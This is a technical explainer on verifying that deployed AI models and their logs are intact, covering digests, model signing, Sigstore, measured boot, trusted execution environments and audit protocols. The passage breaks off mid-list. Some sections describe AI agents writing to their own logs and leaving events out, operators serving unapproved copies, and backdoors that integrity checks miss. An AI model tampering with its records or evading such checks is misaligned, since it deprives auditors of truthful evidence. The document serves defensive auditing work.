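# Verifying that deployed AI systems and their logs are intact

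## What it means for a deployed AI system to be intact

A deployed AI system is intact when the software answering its users is the software that someone examined and approved, and when the records of its activity match what it did. This needs checking because examination and use happen at different times and usually on different machines. After an auditor tests a model and reports the results, the company keeps running the service, updates parts of it, and months later hands over log files. The auditor cannot tell from the test results whether the tested model is still in use, or from the logs alone whether anyone has edited them.

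Ordinary software raises the same problem, and most of the tools for dealing with it come from computer security. The problem is harder for AI systems because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights file, and because some AI systems can write to the records that an auditor will later treat as evidence.

### The parts of a deployed system

A trained model is a set of files containing learned numbers, called weights. A deployed system also includes other artefacts (stored files that determine what the system does), and changing any of these can alter the system's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

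| Part | What it does | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Alter any behaviour, including behaviour that appears only on rare inputs |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered units that the model processes | Garble what goes in and what comes out |
| Configuration | Sets numerical precision, randomness, reasoning effort and the like | Make the same weights more or less accurate |
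| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of the user's text | Loosen or tighten what the model agrees to do |
| Serving code | Runs the model and routes each request to a machine | Send users to a different model |
| Safety classifiers | Screen requests and answers | Let through, block or rewrite answers |
| Harness | Runs an AI agent, passes its tool calls to the outside world and usually writes its log | Widen what the agent can see and do |
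| Logs | Record requests, answers and actions | Hide or invent events |

Unlike the rest of the list, logs seldom affect what the system does, but they are often the only evidence of what it did. The harness matters for systems that take actions as well as generate text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, and *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes the harness as controlling what input the model receives, what it can do and how its working state persists.

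*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes several of these effects. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and time, yields different numbers under the same model name and can lower accuracy. Safety filters block or rewrite answers, so a service can behave quite differently from the model that an evaluator tested on its own. A reference stack of 48 open-source projects for building and running such systems resolves to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code.

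The two researchers also distinguish artefacts that people can read from those they cannot. An engineer who compares two versions of a system prompt can see which sentence changed. If she compares two versions of the weights, she can see that the numbers differ but cannot tell from them what the model will now do. An auditor can therefore rely on her earlier test results only if the weights file is byte for byte the one she tested. Otherwise she has to test again.

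Some parts of a deployed system never exist as a single file. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent in which a program assembles the system prompt at start-up, choosing and ordering text files according to conditions on the machine. Specifying that prompt exactly requires specifying the text files, the program that joins them and the conditions it reads.

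A deployed AI system can get worse even when its model has not changed. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse, and in April Anthropic published a post-mortem that blamed three changes. On 4 March the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, The Decoder reported, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn until it was fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter, which hurt coding quality, and it removed the instruction on 20 April. Willison (2026) noted that all three problems were in the harness, not the models. If that account is right, a check of each model's weights would have passed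 throughout. Nobody had tampered with the system, but Anthropic's own tests missed the faults at first, partly because its staff were using different builds from the public one, according to InfoQ (2026).

### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. For practical purposes, changing a single character of the file always changes the digest. *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares the digest to a fingerprint and lists the properties that justify the comparison.

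Second-preimage resistance means that someone who has the approved file cannot feasibly make a different file with the same digest. This prevents an outsider from substituting a file that would pass a digest check. Collision resistance is a stronger property, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest, even when free to choose both. It protects against a dishonest developer, who could otherwise prepare a well-behaved model and a harmful one that share a digest, give the auditor the first and serve the second. For an ideal function with an *n*-bit digest, finding a collision takes about 2^(*n*/2) attempts, compared with about 2^*n* for a second preimage. Even a collision in the widely used SHA-256, which produces 256-bit digests, would take around 2^128 attempts, far more than is feasible.

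*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a simple check that a file is unchanged. The verifier records the digest *d* = *H*(*A*), where *A* is the approved file and *H* is the hash function. Later she hashes the file in front of her, *A′*, and compares *H*(*A′*) with *d*. An attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded digest can make them match. The check therefore works against such an attacker only if the digest reaches the verifier by a route the attacker does not control, such as her own notes from the day she tested the files. A digest that the operator posts beside the download, and can edit, protects against a damaged transfer but not against the operator.

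Digital signatures let a verifier rely on one trusted public key instead of a separate trusted digest for every file. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer uses a private key, which must stay secret, to compute a signature over the data. Most of the approved schemes compute it from a digest of the data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and a valid one shows that exactly these data were signed with the matching private key.

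She still has to obtain that key "in a trusted manner", as the standard requires, for instance through a certificate from an authority that she already trusts. Otherwise, in the standard's example, anyone could generate a valid key pair, sign a message with it and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer was honest, that nobody had stolen the key, or that the file is the current version. Dhekne's tool, which uses a key that both sides share instead of a public and private pair, accepted replayed records in testing, as its design predicts, because an old file and its matching record are both genuine.

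### Who takes part, and who might tamper

Verifying a deployed AI system involves four parties. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the deployed system and normally holds its logs. The auditor examines the system on someone else's behalf, and the user relies on it. One company may be both developer and operator, or the two may have no direct contact. In explaining why it supports signing model files, Google describes applications that pass through at least three stages (training, fine-tuning and building the product), often in different teams or companies with a public model repository in between. Someone could tamper with the model at each handover. Signing protects the handovers, but Google adds the condition that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, since a model poisoned there could still be given a valid signature.

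Tampering can come from an outsider who has broken in, from the operator, or from an employee acting without the operator's knowledge. An outsider may want to alter the model or only to delete traces of the break-in. The operator and its employees don't need to break in, and they may have ordinary motives, such as saving money by serving a cheaper model or keeping an embarrassing incident out of the logs. To guard against insiders, *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes requiring several people to authorise each deployment, independently verifying that the deployed model matches the authorised one, and periodically comparing the served model with a reference hash. It adds that the hash comparison works poorly during training, when the weights change too often for any reference to stay valid.

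The AI agent itself can also tamper with its records if it has write access to where they are stored. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) therefore treats the agent and the team running it as a single audited party, which writes its own records and may leave things out of them.

A mismatch between digests does not reveal which of these happened, or whether an engineer merely installed an update and told nobody.

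### An auditor in June, and six statements

Suppose in March an auditor tested a company's AI agent, which reads customers' documents and sends emails for them. She computed the digest of the model files herself and kept it. In June she must say whether users are still getting that model, and whether she can rely on the logs for the months between. She has her digest, a copy of the model files that the operator has just supplied, the operator's log files, and an ordinary user account. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the first half of her task "proof of same model". It places very little confidence in the alternative, developers' unverified reports of their own evaluation results.

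What she would like to say breaks into six statements, and a check that supports one of them can leave the next wide open.

1. *The file is the approved one.* The auditor hashes the supplied weights and gets her March digest. She would need to repeat this for the tokenizer, the system prompt and every other artefact she wants to cover.
2. *The approved file is what was loaded.* A correct file in a folder does not show what sits in the memory of the machines that serve users. The operator may keep the approved copy for inspection and run a quantised one. Even the right file may be running among changed software libraries, which its digest cannot reveal.
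3. *The loaded model produced the outputs.* A routing rule may send some requests elsewhere, and a harness with several models at its disposal picks one at each step. The computation can also go wrong. For this reason *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) keeps the integrity of stored data apart from the correctness of the computation: its method first matches hashes, then recomputes parts of the work on protected hardware and compares the results within a small numerical tolerance.
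4. *The log has not been changed.* Even if the right model wrote every answer in May, someone could have edited the record of those answers in June.
5. *The log is complete and true.* Integrity means that nobody changed the recorded entries; completeness means that every event was recorded. In a teaching case of Zhao's, a signed agent log passes verification and contains three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, *Hearsay* (2026), in which cryptographic chaining of a harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, and a log kept outside the harness caught all 28. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but it does not name the records that would settle a claim like the auditor's.
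6. *The system behaved safely.* A complete and true log may be a faithful record of harm. A model that was malicious when someone first recorded its digest will pass every later comparison, as Dhekne points out, and Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, state that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors, meaning harmful behaviour that only a rare trigger brings out.

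The statements build on one another only loosely. Those up to the outputs describe the system, while the one about the log describes its record, and an operator could keep a perfect log of the wrong model. To answer her question in June, the auditor needs evidence about both, because knowing that the approved model ran does not tell her what it did, and a reliable log is of limited use if she cannot say which system it describes.

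### The trusted base

Every check relies on things it does not examine. Its trusted base is the hardware, software, keys and people that must behave correctly for the check to mean anything. The term broadens an older one from computer security, NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, which covers all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms that enforce a computer system's security policy. The word "trusted" is misleading here. TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* explains that a trusted component is one that security depends on, whether or not it is secure.

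In the simplest check, the auditor hashes the model files and compares the result with her March digest. If she does this on the operator's machine, she relies on the operator's hashing program, which could be rigged to print the March digest for any input. If she copies the files to her own laptop, she relies on the laptop instead, and she still has only the operator's word that the copied files are the ones in use.

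*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows that a program can be compromised even when its source code is clean. Thompson describes planting a trap in a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into code a machine can run. Whenever the compiler compiled the login program, it inserted a secret password. This trap was easy to spot in the compiler's source, so he added a second, which inserted both traps whenever the compiler compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted the suspicious lines. The source of both programs was then clean, but any new compiler that the installed one built from it still contained both traps. Checking the source therefore still requires trusting the compiler, and checking the compiler requires trusting the layers beneath it, where Thompson expected tampering to be progressively harder to detect.

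Cesarano and Monperrus find the same pattern in signed records of how a model was made. They write that these records "relocate" the gap from the model to whoever vouches for it, rather than closing it, and that an attacker who controls the training cluster can obtain a valid record for a poisoned model.

Every check still requires the auditor to trust someone, but it can matter a great deal whom she trusts. The operator may have a reason to mislead her, so a check helps when it lets her rely instead on a chip maker or an outside record-keeper, who would have to join in the deception for it to succeed. It helps very little if the operator also runs the component she now relies on.

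## Hashing and signing model files

The auditor can check the files in June against the digest she made in March. However, a regulator or a second auditor who doesn't have her notes must take her word for it, and she cannot use the method on a version she has never held. A signature by someone they all recognise avoids both problems. It supports one of the six statements, that the file is the approved one.

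OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for signing AI models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any size and file type.

### From a folder of files to one signature

A model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, often split over many large files, plus the tokenizer and configuration. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older ways of signing software work poorly for such a folder. If the publisher packs everything into one block and signs that, changing one line of configuration means signing and redistributing the whole block. If the publisher signs each file separately, someone can combine the weights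 of one version with the tokenizer of another, and every signature will still verify.

OMS avoids both problems by signing a list of the files. The procedure has five steps.

1. The signer hashes every file *Fᵢ* and gets its digest, *hᵢ* = *H*(*Fᵢ*).
2. The signer builds the manifest *M*, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest. It has a fixed layout, so the same files always give the same manifest.
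3. The signer computes a signature over the whole manifest, *s* = Sign(*k*, *M*), where *k* is the private key.
4. The signer saves *M*, *s* and the matching public key or certificate in a separate file, the detached signature, which travels beside the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. Before loading the model, the verifier checks *s* against *M* with a public key she trusts. She then hashes the files in front of her and compares each digest with its entry in *M*.

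*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds some refinements. The signer can hash the manifest's entries together into a root digest, so other documents can refer to the whole model by one short string. A verifier who uses only some of the files may check only those, which helps when a repository offers the same weights in several formats.

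She should also look for files that are in the folder but missing from the manifest, because a program might load one of them. CoSAI lists such extra files as a reason for a repository to reject an upload. A manifest covers only what the signer put in the folder. The system prompt, the safety classifiers and the serving code are usually stored elsewhere, so each needs its own manifest.

### A changed configuration file

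Suppose the developer signed a three-file model in March, and in June the operator gives the auditor a folder containing three files with the same names. The digests below are invented and shortened.

| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the June file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 4c1e… | 4c1e… | Match |
| tokenizer.json | 90ab… | 90ab… | Match |
| config.json | d27f… | 03b8… | No match |

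The manifest has not changed, so its signature is still valid, but the check fails because one file no longer matches its entry. The operator cannot fix this by writing the file's new hash, 03b8…, into the manifest. That would invalidate the signature, and the operator does not have the developer's private key to sign the manifest again.

The auditor now knows which file changed, but she cannot tell from the digests whether someone altered an important setting or only added a blank line. If she kept her March copy of the configuration, she can compare it with the current one to find out. She could not do this if the weights had changed.

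Red Hat ran a similar test on a real model, IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct. The engineers signed the model folder and verified it, then deleted config.json and verified it again. The second verification failed with the error "Signature mismatch", which is a little misleading because the signature was intact and the problem was the missing file.

### Held keys and keyless signing

OMS lets signers choose what kind of key to use. A publisher can create one key pair to reuse, keep the private key secret for as long as it is in use, and publish the public key, often in a certificate. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malicious files in the publisher's name, and Google says the average developer would rather not manage keys or replace them after a theft.

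Google recommends Sigstore, a set of signing tools and services that offers what its makers call keyless signing. This method still uses a key pair, but the signer uses it only once and does not need to keep it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the steps. The developer, or the automated job that trains the model, first proves its identity to an identity provider such as GitHub, which issues a token confirming it. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties this identity to the new public key for a short period, long enough to sign one model. The signing program then signs the manifest, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public append-only log. The publisher ships the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model. A verifier can check the signature long after the certificate has expired, because the log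 entry shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.

| | Held key | Keyless signing with Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | A private key, for as long as it is in use | An account or an automated job at the identity provider |
| What the verifier must know | The right public key or certificate | The right identity and identity provider |
| Whom the verifier relies on | The key's holder, and whoever supplied the public key | The identity provider, the certificate authority and the log |
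| How a false signature might come to light | The holder discovers the theft | Someone watching the log sees an entry that the signer did not make |

Keyless signing removes the long-lived secret that a thief could keep using, but it requires trusting more systems. For example, anyone who takes over the developer's GitHub account can sign as the developer. A rogue insider can also still release models as if the company had signed them, though the signature leaves an entry in a public log, which the company will find if it is monitoring the log. Sigstore claims that the log prevents such releases, which seems too strong.

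OMS also permits private Sigstore installations. A company that runs its own certificate authority and log could fabricate any signing history, so an auditor who suspects the company should treat its signatures much like self-signed certificates unless an outside party holds copies of the log.

### Whose signature to expect

To verify a Sigstore signature, the user gives the program the model folder, the signature file, the signer's expected identity and the expected identity provider. The user has to know the identity and provider already, because if she copies the signer's identity from the signature file, a signature by anyone will pass.

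Signature checking is easy to get wrong even with honest instructions. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from NVIDIA's catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, so a careful user would get the certificate once from a different source and keep it. NVIDIA does recommend checking the digest of the verification program.

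The expected signer also depends on what the verifier wants to know. NVIDIA's catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained. A user can confirm with NVIDIA's certificate that these are the files NVIDIA published, but a user who wants to know whether they are the files Meta produced has to either trust NVIDIA or look for a signature by Meta.

Users must know that a model should have a signature, because an attacker who cannot forge one can delete it and present the altered model as one that was never signed. Signing eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering the model only for users who reject the model when its signature is missing, although CoSAI writes that signing eliminates this risk completely. While most models are unsigned, few users will find a missing signature suspicious. Users also need to know which version of the model is current.

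The operator's signature adds little for the auditor in June, because it shows only that the operator stands by the files it handed over, which she could have assumed. The developer's signature, made when training ended, and her own are more useful. If she signed the manifest in March, any later auditor who has her public key can repeat her comparison without access to her notes.

### The cost of hashing very large models

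To compute a digest, a hash function must read every byte of the model. An ordinary hash function works through the file one block at a time, using the result for each block in the calculation for the next. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that took up about 8.6 GB in the paper's tests, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the hash function. At that rate, a 100 GB model would take about five minutes.

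Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, likewise estimate that hashing takes several minutes for a 100 GB model and tens of minutes for one approaching a terabyte. Elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 GB, or 18 to 36 seconds each, which doesn't fit well with the first estimate. Hashing speed varies widely with the hash function and the processor, and many recent CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, so all of these figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates.

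A check that takes minutes is practical for an auditor who runs it once a quarter, but an operator that starts new servers all day may not want to wait each time and will be tempted to check once and store the result. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a stored result goes out of date as soon as someone changes the file. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models as a reason to check before every use, not just on delivery.

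They address this by hashing the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it. A GPU gains little when each step of a calculation must wait for the previous one, so they use a Merkle tree. The program splits the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them independently, so it can process thousands at once. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs and repeats this until one remains. The version that was fastest in most settings reads each layer in place in GPU memory. It was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, and it needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while a simpler version needed a second copy of the whole model.

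The 269 figure is for the hash function SHA3. With SHA-256, which CPUs handle well, the speedup on the same graphics card ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across versions and models, and reached about 52 times on an A100, a data-centre GPU. The CPU in these comparisons also hashed each model as a single stream. OMS lets a signer hash a model's files in parallel, which should narrow the gap for models split into many files.

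GPT2-XL was the largest model that Gan and Ghodsi tested, and it is tiny by current standards. Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing on a GPU cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The claim is plausible, since the transfer alone would take a little over three seconds at the 32 GB a second they give for the link from main memory to the GPU. But it describes a design, so it is weaker evidence than Gan and Ghodsi's timings. Models that exceed the memory of one GPU, which they put at 48 to 80 GB for high-end cards, also have to be sent to the GPU in pieces.

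The root of a Merkle tree differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, so an auditor and the signer must use the same hashing method, including the same block size. Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the verification is honest. Their system protects operators against a model that somebody tampered with before it reached them, but it doesn't protect an auditor against the operator.

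### Derived models

Companies seldom deploy a model exactly as its developer released it, and almost anything they do to it changes the digest.

- Quantising rewrites the weights at lower precision.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further, on new examples, and adjusts some or all of the weights.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.
- Resharding divides the same weights among a different number of files, usually to suit the machines that will run them. No weight changes, yet the new files have new digests.

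A verifier who finds an unfamiliar digest cannot tell whether it belongs to a different model or to the same weights split into different files (resharding). Hashing the weights by layer instead of by file can solve this problem for resharding. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes this method for large models. The digests would stay the same after any resharding that kept each layer's block of numbers whole. Digests by layer also help after fine-tuning that changed only a few layers, because the rest still match. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and put the changes in a small additional file, called an adapter. The original's signature then remains valid, but somebody has to sign the adapter and state which model it belongs to.

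In the other cases, the digests of the parent and child models are unrelated, and only a signed statement can connect them. CoSAI therefore requires anyone who derives a model to sign the new one. A useful statement includes the parent's digest, the child's digest and the process that produced the child from the parent.

Sharif's proposal describes a thorough signed record for linking a quantised model to its original. It is an individual's draft submitted to the internet's standards body, has no official standing and expired on 2 October 2026. The record contains the digests of the full-precision and quantised weights, the quantisation method, the digest of the quantising program, and the largest and average rounding errors for each layer. A verifier could reject a model whose errors were suspiciously large. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, she could also run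 it on the approved weights and compare digests, so she would not have to trust the record's author. Repeating fine-tuning is harder, because she would need the training data, the same hardware and a good deal of money, and might still not get identical weights.

Even a perfect link between two model files shows only that one was derived from the other. Sharif cites research in which models that were harmless at full precision became harmful once quantised, and the attack succeeded 88.7% of the time. If an attacker prepared the original so that ordinary rounding made it harmful, the record of derivation would be accurate and the rounding errors might look normal. The auditor therefore still has to test the quantised model.

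Most published models have no signed link to the model they derive from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% carried a tag naming their source model, but these tags are unsigned. Only 7.1% of the models declared their training datasets.

When nobody signed a link, an investigator can look for signs of shared ancestry in the models' weights. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a program that first compares two models' configurations and, if those are inconclusive, takes five measurements from the weights. One measurement compares how the models arrange word fragments relative to each other, a pattern that differs between training runs and survives fine-tuning. Unlike signing, the program needs no cooperation from the people who made the models.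 The configuration stage may be unreliable because it classes models with identical architecture specifications as related, and models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral share many of the same building blocks. The result is an inference about ancestry and cannot show that a file is byte for byte the approved one.

### Three kinds of signed claim

A link between parent and child is one example of a signed claim about a model. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim, each ending with the words "as attested by identity A".

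| Claim | What A states | What a recipient can check alone |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has this digest | Everything, by hashing the files |
| Provenance | Process P made this model from inputs I | The digests of any inputs she can obtain, and the whole process only if she can repeat it |
| Property | This model has property P, such as a score on a test | The property, if she has the model, the test and the same settings |

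CoSAI's paper recommends that recipients decide whom to trust before looking at any claim, then check the signature, and only then believe the content. If a claim turns out to be false, they trust its author less.

Suppose a developer signs the statement that the model with digest *d* refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a certain test. A valid signature proves that the holder of the developer's key signed that statement about that exact model. Nobody can change 98 to 99 or move the claim to another model without invalidating the signature, and the developer will find it hard to deny having made the claim. The signature does not prove that the developer ran the test, used the system prompt and safety filters that users get, or reported its only attempt rather than the best of twenty. The recipient has to take the developer's word for all of that. A false or misleading claim damages trust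 in the developer only if somebody discovers it, and few people can when the model's weights are secret.

Nothing about signing supports CoSAI's further claim that it makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. If anything, signing a false claim makes it better evidence against its author.

Property claims are more useful when someone other than the developer makes them. CoSAI allows other parties to attach their own claims. For example, the auditor could sign a statement in March that the model with digest *d* passed her tests, listing the tests, the settings and the date. Her report would then identify the exact files instead of just a product name, and anyone who later obtained model files could check whether they were the ones the report describes.

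### How widely publishers sign models

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and describes itself as the first major model repository to do so. OpenSSF also reports working with Kaggle, Google's repository, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. Authors don't have to do anything extra, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. However, CoSAI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, in which case a signature made on upload would cover the altered version. CoSAI advises signing models both when training ends and when they are published.

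There appears to be no published count of signed models for 2026, on Hugging Face or anywhere else. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face and three registries for other software, but that was before OMS existed. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025), which announced the software that implements OMS, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote that public repositories gave no indication whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended in training. In April 2026, Help Net Security still described many repositories as giving limited cryptographic assurance of a model's origin or later changes. Signing every model is evidently feasible for a large publisher, but it does not seem to be normal practice.

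It is harder to judge whether the leading laboratories sign the models they deploy. Employees of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft helped to run CoSAI or write its paper, but that does not show that their companies sign models. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret publishes no files for anyone to verify. It may well sign its files internally, which would protect it against its own staff and suppliers. An outside auditor would benefit only if the laboratory let her, or someone she trusts, hash the files.

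### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed the file, but the file may still be harmful, for example if someone poisoned the model before the developer signed it. Some model files can also run a program on the computer that opens them, and the signature covers that program too. CoSAI gives the example of a company that refuses all models in pickle, a common format with this weakness, even if the signature is valid.

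The signature also does not show that anyone loaded the file. CoSAI advises verifying a model immediately before loading it, which shortens the time in which someone could alter it. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to the machine's memory can still change the weights after the CPU checks them and before they reach the GPU. Hashing the weights on the GPU would shorten this time further.

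None of this constrains the operator, who can get a truthful "Verification succeeded" in front of the auditor and then serve a different copy.

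## Proving what a running machine has loaded

To find out whether the operator is serving a different copy, the auditor needs evidence from the machines that answer users. She cannot rely on their software to identify itself, because the operator could program it to give the expected answer. In remote attestation, a chip records the software as the machine loads it and signs the record with a key that the operator does not hold. The signed record can support the claim that the machine loaded the approved file, and one research system extends remote attestation to individual answers.

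### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages, and each stage loads the next. In measured boot, every stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the digest, or measurement, to a register in a security chip. Software cannot write a value of its choice into this register. It can only ask the chip to extend it, and the chip then computes

new = *H*(old || measurement)

where || joins two strings end to end. Only a restart returns the register to its starting value.

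Suppose a machine loads its firmware, then the kernel (the core of the operating system), then the program that serves the model. Their digests are *f*, *k* and *s*.

| Moment | Value in the register |
|---|---|
| Restart | *r₀* = 0 |
| Before the firmware runs | *r₁* = *H*(*r₀* \|\| *f*) |
| Before the kernel runs | *r₂* = *H*(*r₁* \|\| *k*) |
| Before the serving program runs | *r₃* = *H*(*r₂* \|\| *s*) |

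If the operator installs a different kernel, *r₂* changes, and so does every later value. To get back to *r₃*, the operator would have to find a fake measurement that produces exactly that hash, which is infeasible. The order also matters, because the chip hashes each measurement together with the result of the earlier ones. Loading the kernel before the firmware gives *H*(*H*(*r₀* || *k*) || *f*) instead of *r₂*.

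A malicious kernel cannot keep its own digest out of the register, because the firmware sends it before the kernel runs. However, the kernel can then send the digest of the approved serving program and run a different one. A verifier who finds an unapproved kernel should therefore disregard every digest sent after the kernel's. The verifier has to trust the stage that starts the chain, because nothing measures it. Chip makers usually build that stage into the hardware.

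To get a report, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the register's contents and this number together, using a private key that should never leave the chip. A certificate from the chip maker authenticates the matching public key. The random number shows that the chip made the report after the verifier asked for it. Without it, the operator could save a good report and replay it later.

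When a user asks for a report, the operator could also forward the request to an honest machine and pass back that machine's report. To prevent this, the measured software creates a new key pair when it starts, and the chip includes the public key in the report. Users then encrypt their requests with this key, so only the machine that made the report can read them.

### Trusted execution environments

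Measured boot records how a machine started, but an administrator may still be able to change its memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent that. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a TEE as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". Early versions, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others, so they can run larger AI workloads.

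A hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server, can normally read and change their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt that memory and restrict the hypervisor's access. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), AMD's chips use a table to record who owns each page of physical memory, and a separate security processor sets up this table before any protected virtual machine starts. Anyone who interferes with the set-up can therefore undo the protection.

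Both technologies measure the virtual machine's initial state and sign the measurement on request. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) explains that AMD's report links the initial image to AMD's certificates, and that Intel's works similarly. The verifier no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the administrators, but she must still trust the chip maker, the chip's firmware and the software inside the virtual machine.

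Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which sit outside the main processor's protected memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing, available on its H100 chip, extends the protection to the GPU, which signs its own report. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this feature did not support several GPUs at once, which limits the size of the model. Spoczynski and Melara describe another approach, Intel's TDX Connect, which sets up a secure channel directly between a protected virtual machine and a GPU. Their own system for hashing models on GPUs still lacked hardware attestation in October 2025, but they expected TDX Connect to provide it.

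### Tying the weights to the report

A report on a machine's initial state usually leaves out the model. The serving program reads the weights from disk after the virtual machine has started, and by then the chip has finished measuring. The measured software therefore has to check the weights itself, against a digest that the report covers.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models inside TEEs for its customers, describes its method in *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running*. Its packaging program, Modelwrap, puts the model's files into a read-only disk image, divides the image into 4 KB blocks, and builds a Merkle tree over them, which gives a 32-byte root hash for the whole model. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the kernel's start-up instructions, which the chip measures. Whenever the serving program reads a block, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block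 and checks it against the root. If the block does not match, the program gets an error instead of the data.

The chip has measured the expected root hash and the code that rejects any data that doesn't match it, but not the weights themselves. The serving program needs no changes.

Checking each block of the model as it arrives is safer than checking a signature on the files before loading them, because a hypervisor that controls the disk can swap the data between the signature check and the read. Copying the whole model into protected memory and hashing it there is also safe, but unlike checking each block, it needs enough protected memory to hold the whole model.

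Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on models of up to 554 GB. The hash tree added about 0.8% to the image size, and packaging the largest model, Kimi K2, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading from a fast disk with none of the data cached took about 80% longer, a delay that occurs once per server start. After the weights reach GPU memory, dm-verity no longer checks them, so it doesn't slow the model down or detect changes made there.

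### What outsiders can compare

A valid report gives the verifier a measurement to compare with an expected value. As with a file's digest, she needs the expected value from a source other than the operator. She can calculate it herself by building the virtual machine's image from published source code and measuring the result. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists a public tool for this calculation in its references. This method works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes. Otherwise she needs a signed value from someone she trusts, much as with a signed manifest.

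Tinfoil lets outsiders check the weights of public models. Its open-source software *modelwrap* (2026) downloads an exact version of a model from Hugging Face and builds the same image each time. A customer can compare the image's root hash with those in Tinfoil's public configuration and the attestation report. Tinfoil says its clients can verify this on each request. Schnabl and colleagues mention Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a larger service, as another whose software environment outsiders can inspect.

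When a model is secret, outsiders can compare root hashes between visits to tell whether the model has changed, but not which model it is. An auditor with confidential access can address this by calculating the root hash and publishing it with her findings. Because a Merkle root differs from an ordinary digest, in June the auditor would check the operator's copy against her March digest, package that copy herself, and compare the resulting root hash with the one in the report.

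### Attestable Audits

An auditor may not be allowed to hold the weights, and she may not want the developer to see her test questions, since the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits, which has three protocols, for this situation. The developer and the auditor each send their secrets to a TEE, which runs the audit and later serves the audited model.

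**Preparing the model** is optional, for cases where the full model is too large for the TEE.

1. The TEE starts from a published software image and creates a key pair. It publishes an attestation report covering the image and the public key.
2. The developer checks the report, encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it, and uploads it.
3. The TEE quantises the model and hashes both versions. It returns the smaller one in encrypted form and publishes a report linking the two digests in a transparency log, which anyone can read.

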